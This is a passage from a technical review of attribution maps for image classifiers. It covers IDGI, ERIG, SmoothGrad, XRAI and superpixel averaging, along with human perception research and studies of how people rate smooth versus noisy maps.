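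IDGI, short for Important Direction Gradient Integration, keeps the straight path and changes the weights to

$$w_i = \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If one pixel's gradient is three times another's, the first pixel gets nine times the share. When the output barely changes, $\delta f_k$ is close to zero, so erratic gradients on the flat parts of the path contribute little.

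### ERIG and its temperature

Squaring gives isolated spikes even more weight. Myana and colleagues designed ERIG, or Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, to share out each step more evenly. Among all sets of weights that put at least a given amount on sensitive pixels, measured by $\sum_i w_i g_i^2$, they choose the most even set, the one with the highest entropy. The solution is a softmax over the squared gradients:

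$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how even the weights are. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the pixel with the largest gradient, while a very high one makes the exponents close to zero, so each weight is close to $1/N$ for $N$ pixel values.

Myana and colleagues prove that the part of a map's change that comes from changing weights has an upper limit proportional to $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The part that comes from the change in the classifier's output has a limit that doesn't depend on $\tau$. Raising the temperature therefore pushes the first limit towards zero. As the temperature approaches infinity, all pixels approach the same score, and only the total changes with the image.

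The classifier $f_2$ shows what this does. As before, 0.02 is added to the last two pixels, and black is the baseline.

| Method | Original image | After the change | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI | (0.25, 0.25, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.255, 0.255) | 0.51 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 0.1$ | (0.231, 0.231, 0.019, 0.019) | (0.019, 0.019, 0.236, 0.236) | 0.43 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | (0.130, 0.130, 0.120, 0.120) | (0.122, 0.122, 0.133, 0.133) | 0.022 |
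| ERIG, $\tau = 100$ | (0.1252, 0.1252, 0.1248, 0.1248) | (0.1273, 0.1273, 0.1277, 0.1277) | 0.005 |

ERIG moves less than a twentieth as far as IDGI at a temperature of 3, and about a hundredth as far at 100. Yet the top two pixels swap places completely in every row. A removal test would give all four maps the same result, because the pixels are in the same order. The four maps also look identical once the software rescales each one to run from 0 to 1.

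Myana and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1,000. Removal-test scores and overlap with the object were best at intermediate values, and the team settled on 3. They report that at higher temperatures the weights no longer distinguish informative pixels from others. The right temperature also depends on the pixel scale. If software stores pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the squared gradients shrink by a factor of about 65,000, and a temperature of 3 would make the weights almost uniform.

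### The ERIG comparison

Myana and colleagues compared six methods on six ImageNet networks, three of them transformers. The table averages their results over the networks. The accuracy-information curve restores pixels to a blurred image and plots accuracy against how much of the image's structure has returned. Overlap is the shared area of the map and the object, divided by their combined area. Relative instability is the percentage change in the map divided by the percentage change in the image, taking the largest ratio from 50 random changes. Blur Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blurred version of the image.

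| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy-information (higher) | Deletion (lower) | Overlap with object (higher) | Relative instability (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.134 | 2.0 |
| IDGI | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.014 | 15.0 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.039 | 38.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.059 | 44.9 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.060 | 9.5 |
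| SmoothGrad | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.102 | 35.5 |

SmoothGrad has the lowest insertion and accuracy-information scores on all six networks and is one of the two worst methods on deletion. But on five of the six, its maps overlap the object better than those of any method except ERIG. IDGI has excellent removal scores but almost no overlap. Its attribution is concentrated in a few very high spikes, and the overlap measure rescales each map by its highest value, which leaves the rest of the object near zero.

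Across the three removal tests, ERIG scores an average of only 0.44% better than the best rival in each comparison. It wins nine of the 18 comparisons and loses the rest. The average is positive because ERIG's insertion score on MobileNetV4, a small network, beats the next method by 16%. Without that result, ERIG would trail by about 0.4% on average, as it does on a second dataset, which covers cat and dog breeds.

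Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is on average about 47 times more stable than the next-best method across both datasets. Two of the three measures behind this figure use the plain distance between maps, so they favour maps with small or evenly spread scores. The third is the relative instability in the table. By that measure, ERIG's advantage on ImageNet ranges from 1.4 to 12.7 times, depending on the network. ERIG had the worst relative instability of the six methods, 26.0, on one transformer trained on the pet breeds.

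Even the relative measure is hard to interpret for nearly uniform maps. A map with the same score everywhere would get a value of 1 whenever the image and the output changed by the same percentage. ERIG's values on ImageNet, which run from 0.8 to 4.9, therefore don't distinguish a map with a stable pattern from one with little pattern to lose. Top-$k$ overlap or rank correlation between the maps before and after the change would distinguish them.

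ERIG also had the lowest relative instability when Myana and colleagues searched for the changes that would alter the maps most, instead of using random ones. The relative instability of Integrated Gradients and IDGI was at least 3.6 times as high.

### Measuring the noise in a map

Myana and colleagues also propose two measures of noise, both borrowed from photography. LINV-C passes a small filter over the map:

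$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter gives zero on a flat area or an even slope and a large value on a checkerboard. The squared results give an estimate of the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the score is $-\log_{10} \sigma^2$, so a higher score means a cleaner map. LINV-P cuts the map into patches, finds the patterns they share, and counts the remaining variation as noise. The two measures agree closely.

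ERIG scores between 16.8 and 20.7 on LINV-C, and no other method exceeds 10.9. Each unit means ten times less variance, so ERIG's variance is more than 500,000 times lower than any other method's. On ResNet101, its score of 16.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.000000004. ERIG's weights add up to 1 at every step, so if the output rises by 1 between the black image and the real one, the average pixel scores about 0.00002. The fine-scale variation is about 0.02% of that. IDGI's scores have the same total, but their fine-scale variation is about as large as the average score. The filter ignores gradual changes, so larger regions of an ERIG map may still differ by more.

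LINV rewards flat maps by design. Dividing every score in a map by 1,000 raises LINV by 6 units without changing how the map looks, and a blank map would have an infinitely high LINV. LINV rose steadily with the temperature, even where the other measures got worse. The filter also can't distinguish a checkerboard caused by noise from one caused by a classifier that uses every other pixel. Myana and colleagues state that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness and that these measures should be used alongside others.

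They recommend LINV as a low-compute substitute for stability tests because its rankings of methods have correlations above 0.9 with those from the two stability measures that, like LINV, depend on the scale of the scores. The correlation with relative instability is only about 0.5, and it falls to about 0.2 when ERIG is excluded.

### Why the results on smoothing disagree

SmoothGrad came last in the ERIG comparison, although smoothing helps in other studies. The results differ partly because Myana and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with methods that follow a path from a baseline and left out the raw gradient, so their test could not show whether averaging improves on it. In the ResNet50 results by Muzellec and colleagues, SmoothGrad scores 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the raw gradient, and is about level with Integrated Gradients. On their other two networks, it does better than the raw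 gradient but worse than Integrated Gradients.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the value used to fill deleted pixels. Deleting a pixel is a large change, while SmoothGrad describes the effect of modest changes around the image. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros describes the change from zeros to the image, so it has an advantage when the fill is also zero. When the fill was noise instead, the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.24 to 0.06, while SmoothGrad's fell only from 0.23 to 0.18.

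Another likely cause is that positive and negative derivatives cancel out. Myana and colleagues tested this by giving ERIG's weights the sign of the gradient and changing nothing else. On a standard vision transformer, the insertion score fell from 0.69 to 0.41 and the deletion score worsened from 0.49 to 0.75, close to SmoothGrad's 0.37 and 0.80. Overlap with the object rose from 0.12 to 0.18. They explain that pixels on the object tend to push the output in the same direction all along the path, whereas the influence of background pixels keeps changing direction and cancels out. The signed map looks more like the object but omits pixels the classifier responds to. This fits the success of SmoothGrad-Squared in ROAR, since squaring prevents the cancelling.

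Some of the disagreement is only about what "fidelity" means. Ye and Farnia found that smoothing lowers fidelity, by which they mean closeness to the unsmoothed map. The FORGrad results show that filtering can move a map away from the raw gradient and also improve its score on a removal test.

SmoothGrad orders single pixels badly but can be among the best methods at identifying which parts of a bird the classifier relies on, so the size of the removed pieces may matter most for deciding what smooth maps are good for. Myana and colleagues also used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds made of separate parts such as beaks and wings. One of its tests deletes a whole part at a time and checks whether the map's ranking of the parts matches how much each deletion lowers the class score. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking with no relation to the drops scores 0.5. SmoothGrad came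 first on two of the three networks, with 0.78 on a transformer and 0.71 on VGG16, narrowly ahead of ERIG's 0.77 and 0.70. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.55, behind IDGI's 0.62.

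## How people perceive continuous objects, and maps built to match

People see a beak or a wing as a unit at a glance, but a classifier receives only an array of pixel values. Several methods therefore build such units into the attribution map. To judge these methods, it helps to know how people form the units, how much of an object they need to see to recognise it, and whether classifiers work in a similar way.

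### How people group what they see

In 1923 Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, drew rows of dots and varied the gaps between them. Evenly spaced dots look like a single line, but if every second gap is wider, they look like pairs. Wagemans (2012) reviews a century of research on such effects. People group elements that are close together (proximity), that share a colour, size or orientation (similarity), that lie along a smooth line (good continuation), that enclose an area (closure), or that touch (connectedness).

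The Gestalt psychologists saw all this as one law, Prägnanz, by which people organise what they see in the best way conditions allow. In *Prägnanz in visual perception*, Van Geert and Wagemans (2023) point out that the law is of little use until someone specifies what "best" means. Researchers have since measured the separate factors. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) conclude from these studies that no single factor is essential, and that some combinations give a stronger impression of an object than others.

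Proximity follows a precise rule. Oyama showed people rectangular grids of dots and recorded how long they saw rows and how long they saw columns. With $d_h$ and $d_v$ for the horizontal and vertical gaps, the ratio of the two times was

$$\frac{t_{\text{rows}}}{t_{\text{columns}}} = \left(\frac{d_h}{d_v}\right)^{-2.89}$$

If the vertical gaps in a grid of dots are twice as wide as the horizontal ones, people see rows for about 7.4 times as long as they see columns. Proximity is also the most useful cue in photographs. Elder and Goldberg had people trace contours and calculated how well each cue predicts which fragment of an edge comes next. According to Wagemans, proximity removed about 75% of the uncertainty, while good continuation and similarity removed about 10% each.

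Field, Hayes and Hess isolated good continuation by hiding a path of short, tilted elements among many others with random tilts. People easily found the path if its elements pointed along it, but could not see it if its elements pointed in random directions. The evidence for closure is weaker, because closed contours were only slightly easier to detect than open ones once researchers controlled for good continuation. Evidence for connectedness includes the case of a patient with brain damage who could see only one object at a time. He could not tell a display of red and green circles from one with a single colour until lines joined each red circle to a green one.

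People also divide a scene into figure and ground. They see one side of a border as an object and the other side as background that continues behind it. They tend to see small, surrounded, symmetrical or convex regions as the figure, though the strength of the effect depends on the display. In one experiment, people saw convex regions as the figure in 57% of trials with two regions and in 89% of trials with eight.

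In a map of scattered bright pixels, the dots look alike, so viewers can't sort them by similarity, and a single pixel has no direction to line up with its neighbours. Viewers therefore group the dots mainly by proximity and connectedness. If the dots are denser on a dog than on the grass, a viewer can see a dog-shaped patch even though the map has no smooth region. But people also group dots that are close together by chance. If 500 bright pixels lie at random in a 224 by 224 image, about 38 of them touch another one, counting diagonals, and form small clumps. Blurring groups nearby dots before the viewer sees the map and turns them into bright, surrounded blobs, which people tend to see as figures regardless of what produced them.

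### Cohesion and continuity

Studying infants can show how people perceive objects before they know what kinds of objects exist. Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block, until the infants looked at it only half as long as at first. They then showed the infants a complete rod and a rod with a gap in the middle, because infants look longer at what seems new to them. If the two visible ends had moved together behind the block, the infants looked longer at the broken rod, which suggests they had perceived a single rod. If the rod had stood still, they looked at both equally, even if the ends were aligned and the same colour. Adults saw one rod in both cases.

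In a later version, the infants sat in a moving chair, so a stationary rod shifted across their field of view. They again looked equally at both test rods. They perceived a single rod only when the rod itself moved, even when it moved with the chair so that its image stayed in place. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, concludes that infants first perceive surfaces in three dimensions and only then group them into objects. Under cohesion, one of the principles they use, two points on a surface belong to the same object only if a path of connected surface points links them. Spelke (1994) also states a principle of continuity, by which a moving object follows a single connected path through space and time.

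However, Wagemans cites studies in which infants of three to four months grouped still patterns by proximity, good continuation and connectedness.

Spelke's principles of continuity and cohesion describe objects, not smoothness in a picture. Continuity concerns an object's path over time, but an attribution map is a single still array. Cohesion determines which surface points belong to the same object, not how much each point contributed to a decision. For example, all the points on a dog belong to the same object even if only those on its ears affect the class score.

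### Recognising objects from fragments

People don't need a whole object to recognise it. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, showed people faces through a mask with a few soft round holes in random places. They adjusted the number of holes so that people answered correctly about 75% of the time. For each point of the face, they then calculated

$$\frac{\text{visibility of the point, added up over correct trials}}{\text{visibility of the point, added up over all trials}}$$

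A high ratio at a point means that seeing it helped people answer correctly. The same faces gave different maps for different tasks. The mouth mattered most for judging whether a face was expressive, while the eyes mattered more for judging its sex or identity. RISE applies nearly the same procedure to a classifier, using the class probability instead of right and wrong answers. Both methods produce smooth maps because their masks have soft edges.

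Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, searched for the smallest image patches that people can still recognise. They started with ten images and repeatedly cropped a corner or lowered the resolution, by about a fifth each time, until most people no longer recognised any of the smaller versions. They needed more than 14,000 participants because someone who has seen a larger patch will recognise a smaller one. The minimal patches often showed only a small part of the object, and one further, barely noticeable reduction could sharply lower the number of people who recognised it.

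If a person names a horse from such a patch, a faithful importance map for that person would therefore cover only part of the horse. The map could still be a connected region rather than scattered dots, because the patches were connected pieces of the image, and people who recognised one could usually also point out the parts inside it.

### Reverse correlation

Reverse correlation measures the influence of single pixels on a person's decisions. Over thousands of trials, a person looks at an image with fresh random noise $z$ added and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a face is smiling. The researcher then averages the noise separately for the two answers and subtracts:

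$$C = \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{yes}] - \mathbb{E}[z \mid \text{no}]$$

A pixel is bright in this map, called a classification image, if the person tended to answer "yes" when the noise made that pixel brighter.

The calculation is closely related to SmoothGrad. Let $r$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and let $p$ be the share of "yes" answers. Because the noise averages to zero, $C$ equals $\mathbb{E}[z\,r]/(p(1-p))$. If the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, Stein's lemma turns this into

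$$C = \frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)} \, \nabla P_\sigma(x)$$

where $P_\sigma(x)$ is the probability of a "yes", averaged over the noise. Apart from a constant factor, a classification image is the SmoothGrad map of a person.

Classification images are very noisy, because nobody can compute a person's gradient and each trial gives only one bit. Suppose someone gives equal weight to all 10,000 pixels of a 100 by 100 image, answers "yes" when the noise adds up to more than zero, and never makes a mistake. Each pixel in the map then has an expected value of $0.016\sigma$, while random variation after $n$ trials has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal only after about 15,700 trials. Averaging over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels reduces the random variation fivefold, so the two are equal after about 630 trials.

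Researchers therefore often smooth these maps. Gosselin and Schyns (2003), in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, asked people to detect a letter S in pure noise. Even with 20,000 trials per person, the S shape emerged in the results only after filtering. Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate Statistical Tests for Smooth Classification Images*, developed significance tests for smoothed maps.

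The practice of smoothing classification images gives only weak support for blurring a classifier's gradient. Smoothing reduces measurement error in these images but may hide fine detail that the person used. A raw gradient map has no such error, because the backward pass computes the derivative for every pixel. The case for smoothing is stronger for methods that rely on random samples, such as RISE, but drawing more samples would also reduce their error, and this is much easier than running more trials with a person.

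### How human importance maps become smooth

Some researchers judge attribution maps by how well they match a human importance map, which shows the regions people look at or mark as important. There are three common ways to collect one, and all of them produce smooth maps:

- An eye tracker records the points where people look. Researchers usually replace each point with a soft blob about as wide as the area of sharp vision, partly because the tracker isn't accurate to the pixel.
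- In the online game ClickMe, players paint over the parts of a photograph that they consider important, and a computer partner tries to recognise the object from the painted parts. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, collected nearly half a million such maps. A brush has a width, and one 15 pixels wide marks 224 other pixels along with the one at its centre.
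- People draw a box or an outline around the object, and every pixel inside gets the same score.

A drawn box of 100 by 100 pixels has a total variation of 400, because scores differ only along its edge. If the same 10,000 pixels were scattered so that no two were adjacent, the total variation would be 40,000. Nobody could draw such a map by hand, so researchers can't use these methods to find out whether people rely on scattered pixels.

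Averaging over people makes the maps even smoother. If half of the participants mark a dog's ears and the other half its muzzle, the average covers most of the head, although no participant marked both areas.

An attribution map can match a human map better simply because it is blurred. Suppose a classifier's map consists of the human map plus independent scatter whose standard deviation is three times as large. The correlation between the two maps is $1/\sqrt{1 + 9} = 0.32$. Averaging over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels hardly changes the smooth human map but reduces the scatter to 0.6 times that map's standard deviation, which raises the correlation to $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.36} = 0.86$. The correlation rises just as much if the scatter marks pixels that the classifier really uses.

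*A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations* (Judd, Durand and Torralba, 2012) compared ten models that predict where people look. Models with blurrier maps generally predicted fixations well, and adding blur and a preference for the centre of the image improved the others. Attribution maps explain a classifier rather than predict gaze, but they are compared with human maps in the same way. A fair test of an attribution method should therefore include equally blurred maps from an untrained network or from a different image.

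Human maps also depend on the task. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, estimated which parts of an image matter when people judge how similar two objects are. They removed the feature maps in the last convolutional layer of a VGG network one at a time, and gave a high weight to those whose removal made the network's similarities agree less with people's. They then combined the weighted feature maps into a heatmap of each image. These heatmaps overlapped with predicted gaze, but in some images the important regions were not the most eye-catching ones. The heatmaps are only indirect evidence about people, since their shapes come from the network's coarse features.

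### Learned masks with a smoothness penalty

One way to get a continuous map is to search for it. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Each pixel has a mask value $m_i$, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with a blurred version, a constant colour or noise. In simplified form, the program minimises

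$$\lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) \; + \; \lambda_2 \, \mathrm{TV}(m) \; + \; f_c(x, m)$$

The first term keeps the removed region small, the second penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, and the third is the class probability after the removal. The method also optimises a coarse mask and then enlarges it.

Fong and Vedaldi added these restrictions because the search otherwise finds something like an adversarial example. In one case, the mask had fine swirls along the rim of a cup, which changed the prediction without hiding the cup. Such a mask shows a way to change the classifier's output, but they wanted to know what happens when part of the object is missing.

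The penalty can make the best mask remove pixels that the classifier ignores. Suppose the classifier is $f_1 = x_1 + x_3$, all four pixels have the value 1, removed pixels become black, and $\lambda_1 = 0.1$. If $\lambda_2$ is below 0.05, the best mask removes only pixels 1 and 3. Between 0.05 and 0.1, it also removes pixel 2, and above 0.1 it removes all four. The output drops to zero in all three cases, so we can't tell from the output alone that the larger masks include irrelevant pixels.

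A continuous mask can still cover only part of an object. Fong and Vedaldi tested their masks on animal photographs with the eyes and feet marked. In all 76 animal classes, the eyes were more important on average than the feet.

### Training a network to have smooth maps

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021) put the penalty into the training of the classifier instead. Their paper, *Improving Performance of Deep Learning Models with Axiomatic Attribution Priors and Expected Gradients*, calls a preference for certain maps an attribution prior. For images, the network minimises

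$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \Big( |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}| \Big)$$

where $\phi_{i,j}$ is the attribution of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The attributions come from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines drawn from the training images and so avoids having to choose a single one.

The networks trained this way had smoother maps and stayed more accurate on noisy test images. The training directly rewards smooth maps, so the accuracy result matters more. It suggests that the network itself changed in a useful way. As with adversarial training, though, the map describes only the retrained network.

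A penalty on maps can also change them without improving the network. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes networks fine-tuned so that their maps highlighted the wrong places while accuracy hardly changed. If a network was trained to have smooth maps, a smooth map is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on whole objects.

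### Ranking regions with XRAI

XRAI scores regions of an image instead of single pixels and leaves the classifier unchanged. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) describe it in *XRAI: Better Attributions Through Regions*. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar colour and texture, several times over, from fine to coarse. The segments overlap.
2. Compute Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline and average the two maps.
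3. For each segment, add up the attributions of the pixels that the map doesn't yet include, and divide by the number of those pixels.
4. Add the segment with the highest result to the map, and repeat the last two steps until the map covers the image.

Segments enter the map in order of attribution per pixel, and this order gives their ranking. A segment of 100 pixels with a total attribution of 4 therefore comes before one of 400 pixels with a total of 8. Using two baselines avoids the problem that black pixels get no attribution when the baseline is black.

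Kapishnikov and colleagues report that XRAI did better than other methods on ImageNet. Their main test was the accuracy-information curve that Myana and colleagues later used for ERIG. This test, like others that restore pixels, tends to favour compact regions, so part of XRAI's advantage may come from the segments rather than from a better ranking.

### Averaging within superpixels

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, use segments in a simpler way. A standard algorithm divides the image into superpixels, which are small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. Every pixel $i$ in a superpixel $S$ then gets the average gradient of the group:

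$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}$$

If every pixel in the superpixel becomes brighter by the same tiny amount, the output changes at a rate equal to this average times the number of pixels. The map is therefore correct about uniform changes to each superpixel.

Gong and colleagues prove that such averaging can't increase the distance between the maps of two networks. The squared distance falls by

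$$\sum_S |S| \cdot \mathrm{Var}_S(D)$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two raw maps and $\mathrm{Var}_S$ is its variance within superpixel $S$. Take the classifiers $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$, with the pixels grouped into a left and a right pair. Their raw maps, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), have a squared distance of 2. The difference is (1, −1, 0, 0), with a variance of 1 in the left pair and 0 in the right, so the formula gives a reduction of 2. Both maps become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They now agree perfectly, but they also give credit to pixel 4, which neither classifier uses.

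The proof works for any fixed grouping of pixels, even a random one, so it doesn't show that superpixels are a good choice. To justify superpixels, Gong and colleagues assume that pixels in a superpixel usually belong to the same object and affect the prediction in the same way.

In their experiments, superpixels considerably raised the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps of separately trained networks. The networks were ResNet-18s trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and two EfficientNets for ImageNet from different software packages. Some of the gain may come from the superpixels themselves, which depend only on the image and so have the same borders in both maps. Where a comparison window lies inside one superpixel, both maps are flat and the part of SSIM that compares patterns is at its maximum. This can't be the whole explanation, because very large superpixels, which contain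 more such windows, lowered the SSIM again.

They also ran pixel-removal tests on 200 ImageNet images, and compared superpixels with the same number of square patches. The values are percentages.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better): pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Insertion (higher is better): pixels | Superpixels | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 |
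| Integrated Gradients | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 60.3 | 63.7 | 60.9 |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad | 14.9 | 13.7 | 19.3 | 61.9 | 61.6 | 60.7 |

Superpixels improved insertion for three of the four methods, but the deletion results were mixed, and Integrated Gradients got clearly worse. A third measure, μFidelity, changed by about one percentage point or less. For the raw gradient, squares raised the insertion score by 3.8 points over single pixels, and superpixels raised it by 8.7. Forming compact groups therefore accounts for some of the improvement, and following the edges in the image adds more. Random groups of scattered pixels did much worse than single pixels.

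Gong and colleagues recommend dividing an ImageNet photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels. In a 224 by 224 image, each would contain only 25 to 50 pixels. The grouping that worked best is therefore much finer than the objects people see. An object that fills a quarter of the image would consist of several hundred superpixels.

### Whether a map should show whole objects

The argument for whole-object maps assumes that classifiers recognise objects as people do. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 chose the shape only 22% of the time and otherwise chose the texture.

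*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a classifier that processes small image patches separately and averages the evidence from them. BagNet ignores where each patch is, so it can't use an object's overall shape. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, its top five predictions still included the correct class for 87.6% of images.

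In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that networks could often classify ImageNet photographs from the background alone, though more accurate networks tended to depend less on it. When they put objects that a network had classified correctly onto the most misleading backgrounds, the network misclassified up to 87.5% of them. A map that showed only the object would hide the cause of those errors.

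*Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 networks with human data that included ClickMe maps. The more accurate a network was, the less its gradient-based maps tended to match the parts of an image that mattered to people. Noisier gradients could explain some of this mismatch, but a method that made all these maps look human would hide any real difference between networks and people.

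Averaging within regions works especially poorly for texture. For example, the function $f = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4$ detects stripes, and its raw gradient map is (1, −1, 1, −1). If all four pixels form one superpixel, the average gradient is zero and the map is blank, because brightening all four pixels equally doesn't change the output. Taking absolute values before averaging would give (1, 1, 1, 1), which shows where the stripes matter but loses the alternating signs that show the classifier responds to stripes.

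A smooth map can highlight the right region and still suggest the wrong reason for the classification. If a classifier recognises an elephant by its skin texture, the important region may well be elephant-shaped, and a viewer will probably assume that the classifier uses that shape. Cutting the highlighted region into patches and shuffling them would test this assumption. If the class score hardly changes, the classifier wasn't relying on the shape.

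## How people rate smooth and noisy maps

Smoothing is supposed to make maps easier for people to use, and the most direct way to check is to ask people what they think of them. In the few experiments that have done this, viewers mostly preferred maps with less visible noise. We can learn from their answers which maps they like and think fit the object, but not which maps describe the classifier correctly.

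### Ratings of three training methods

Bhusal and colleagues showed raw gradient maps to 65 master's and doctoral students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they were only 28 or 32 pixels wide. Each image had three maps, one from their naturally trained network, one from their adversarially trained network, and one from the adversarially trained network with the added filter. The students saw the maps in random order and didn't know which network each came from.

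Each student rated 60 maps by scoring two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that the explanation gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and the second was that they trusted the model's classification based on the explanation. At the end, they saw the three maps of an image side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

The table compares their answers (mean ± standard deviation) with the removal scores of the same networks. The removal score is the average drop when the ROAD test removes the highest-scoring pixels, so a higher value suggests a more faithful map.

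| | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 ± 0.75 | 2.99 ± 0.93 | 3.33 ± 1.03 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 ± 0.82 | 3.08 ± 0.90 | 3.14 ± 1.01 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Removal score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Removal score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training raised both ratings by about one point, more than the ratings' standard deviation. The filter added 0.34 to sufficiency but only 0.06 to trust. If the trust ratings were normally distributed, a random rating of the filtered network would be higher than a random rating of the unfiltered one about 52% of the time. The side-by-side choice makes the filter look much more successful, partly because viewers must choose the clearer map even if the difference is slight.

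Bhusal and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-10}$ for every pair of networks, including the two with nearly equal trust ratings. Such values would mean the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure its size. The tests are also hard to reconstruct, because if 65 students rated 60 maps each, there should be 3,900 ratings per statement, but the F-values and p-values of the analysis of variance imply only 840. That analysis also treats all ratings as independent, although each student gave many.

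The maps come from three different classifiers, so the study can't show that smoothing a given classifier's map improves its ratings. The students trusted the natural network least, although it makes about half as many errors on ordinary images as the other two. The natural network is also much easier to fool with adversarial changes, but the students couldn't have learned about either property from the maps. The removal scores differ much less between the networks than the ratings do.

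The students' comments suggest they judged each map by how well it matched the object. They often called the natural network's maps "too noisy" and the adversarial ones "sharper but incomplete", and one student praised a filtered map because it "better matches the object". The students weren't asked to predict what a network would do with a new image, so the study doesn't show whether the preferred maps helped anyone understand the networks.

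### Preference tests with a fixed classifier

To test smoothing itself, a study would show people noisy and smooth maps of the same classifier. Few such studies seem to exist. The closest is in *SS-CAM* (Wang, Naidu and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a variant of Score-CAM. Like Grad-CAM, Score-CAM computes a weighted sum of a late layer's coarse feature maps. It masks the image with each feature map and uses the resulting class score to set that map's weight. SS-CAM repeats this with random noise added to either the feature map or the masked image, and averages the scores.

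Ten people with no knowledge of deep learning looked at 250 ImageNet photographs from five classes. For each photograph, they saw six unlabelled maps of the same VGG-16 network and chose the one that gave the most insight into the object. The table shows how they voted, apart from the 8.8% of votes that were "not sure". It also shows the average drop, the percentage fall in the class score when the network is given only what the map highlights. A lower drop is better.

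| Map | Votes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.8% | 89.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.4% | 89.8% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 16.8% | 90.9% |
| Score-CAM | 14.9% | 90.1% |
| SS-CAM, noise in feature maps | 14.6% | 89.0% |
| SS-CAM, noise in masked image | 20.6% | 90.2% |

Averaging over noise increased the votes for Grad-CAM++ and for one version of Score-CAM, but not for the other version. The two most popular maps also had the worst average drops. However, the average drops of all the maps were within two percentage points of each other, and Wang, Naidu and colleagues measured them with fewer noisy copies than they used in the preference test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the popular maps are less faithful, but it gives no sign that viewers recognised the more faithful ones.

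The study also provides little evidence about how people rate scattered dots. All six methods combine coarse feature maps, and the noise in SS-CAM only changes the weights. Viewers therefore compared soft blobs with each other, rather than a raw gradient map with its SmoothGrad version.

Earlier, in *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) showed 13 people without training in the field Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps of one VGG-16 network and asked which map best described the object in the image. Grad-CAM++ got more votes, although viewers saw no difference in about a third of cases. The paper interprets the votes as trust in the model, even though the question was about the object. The two methods also weight the gradients differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

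### How display affects judgements of fit

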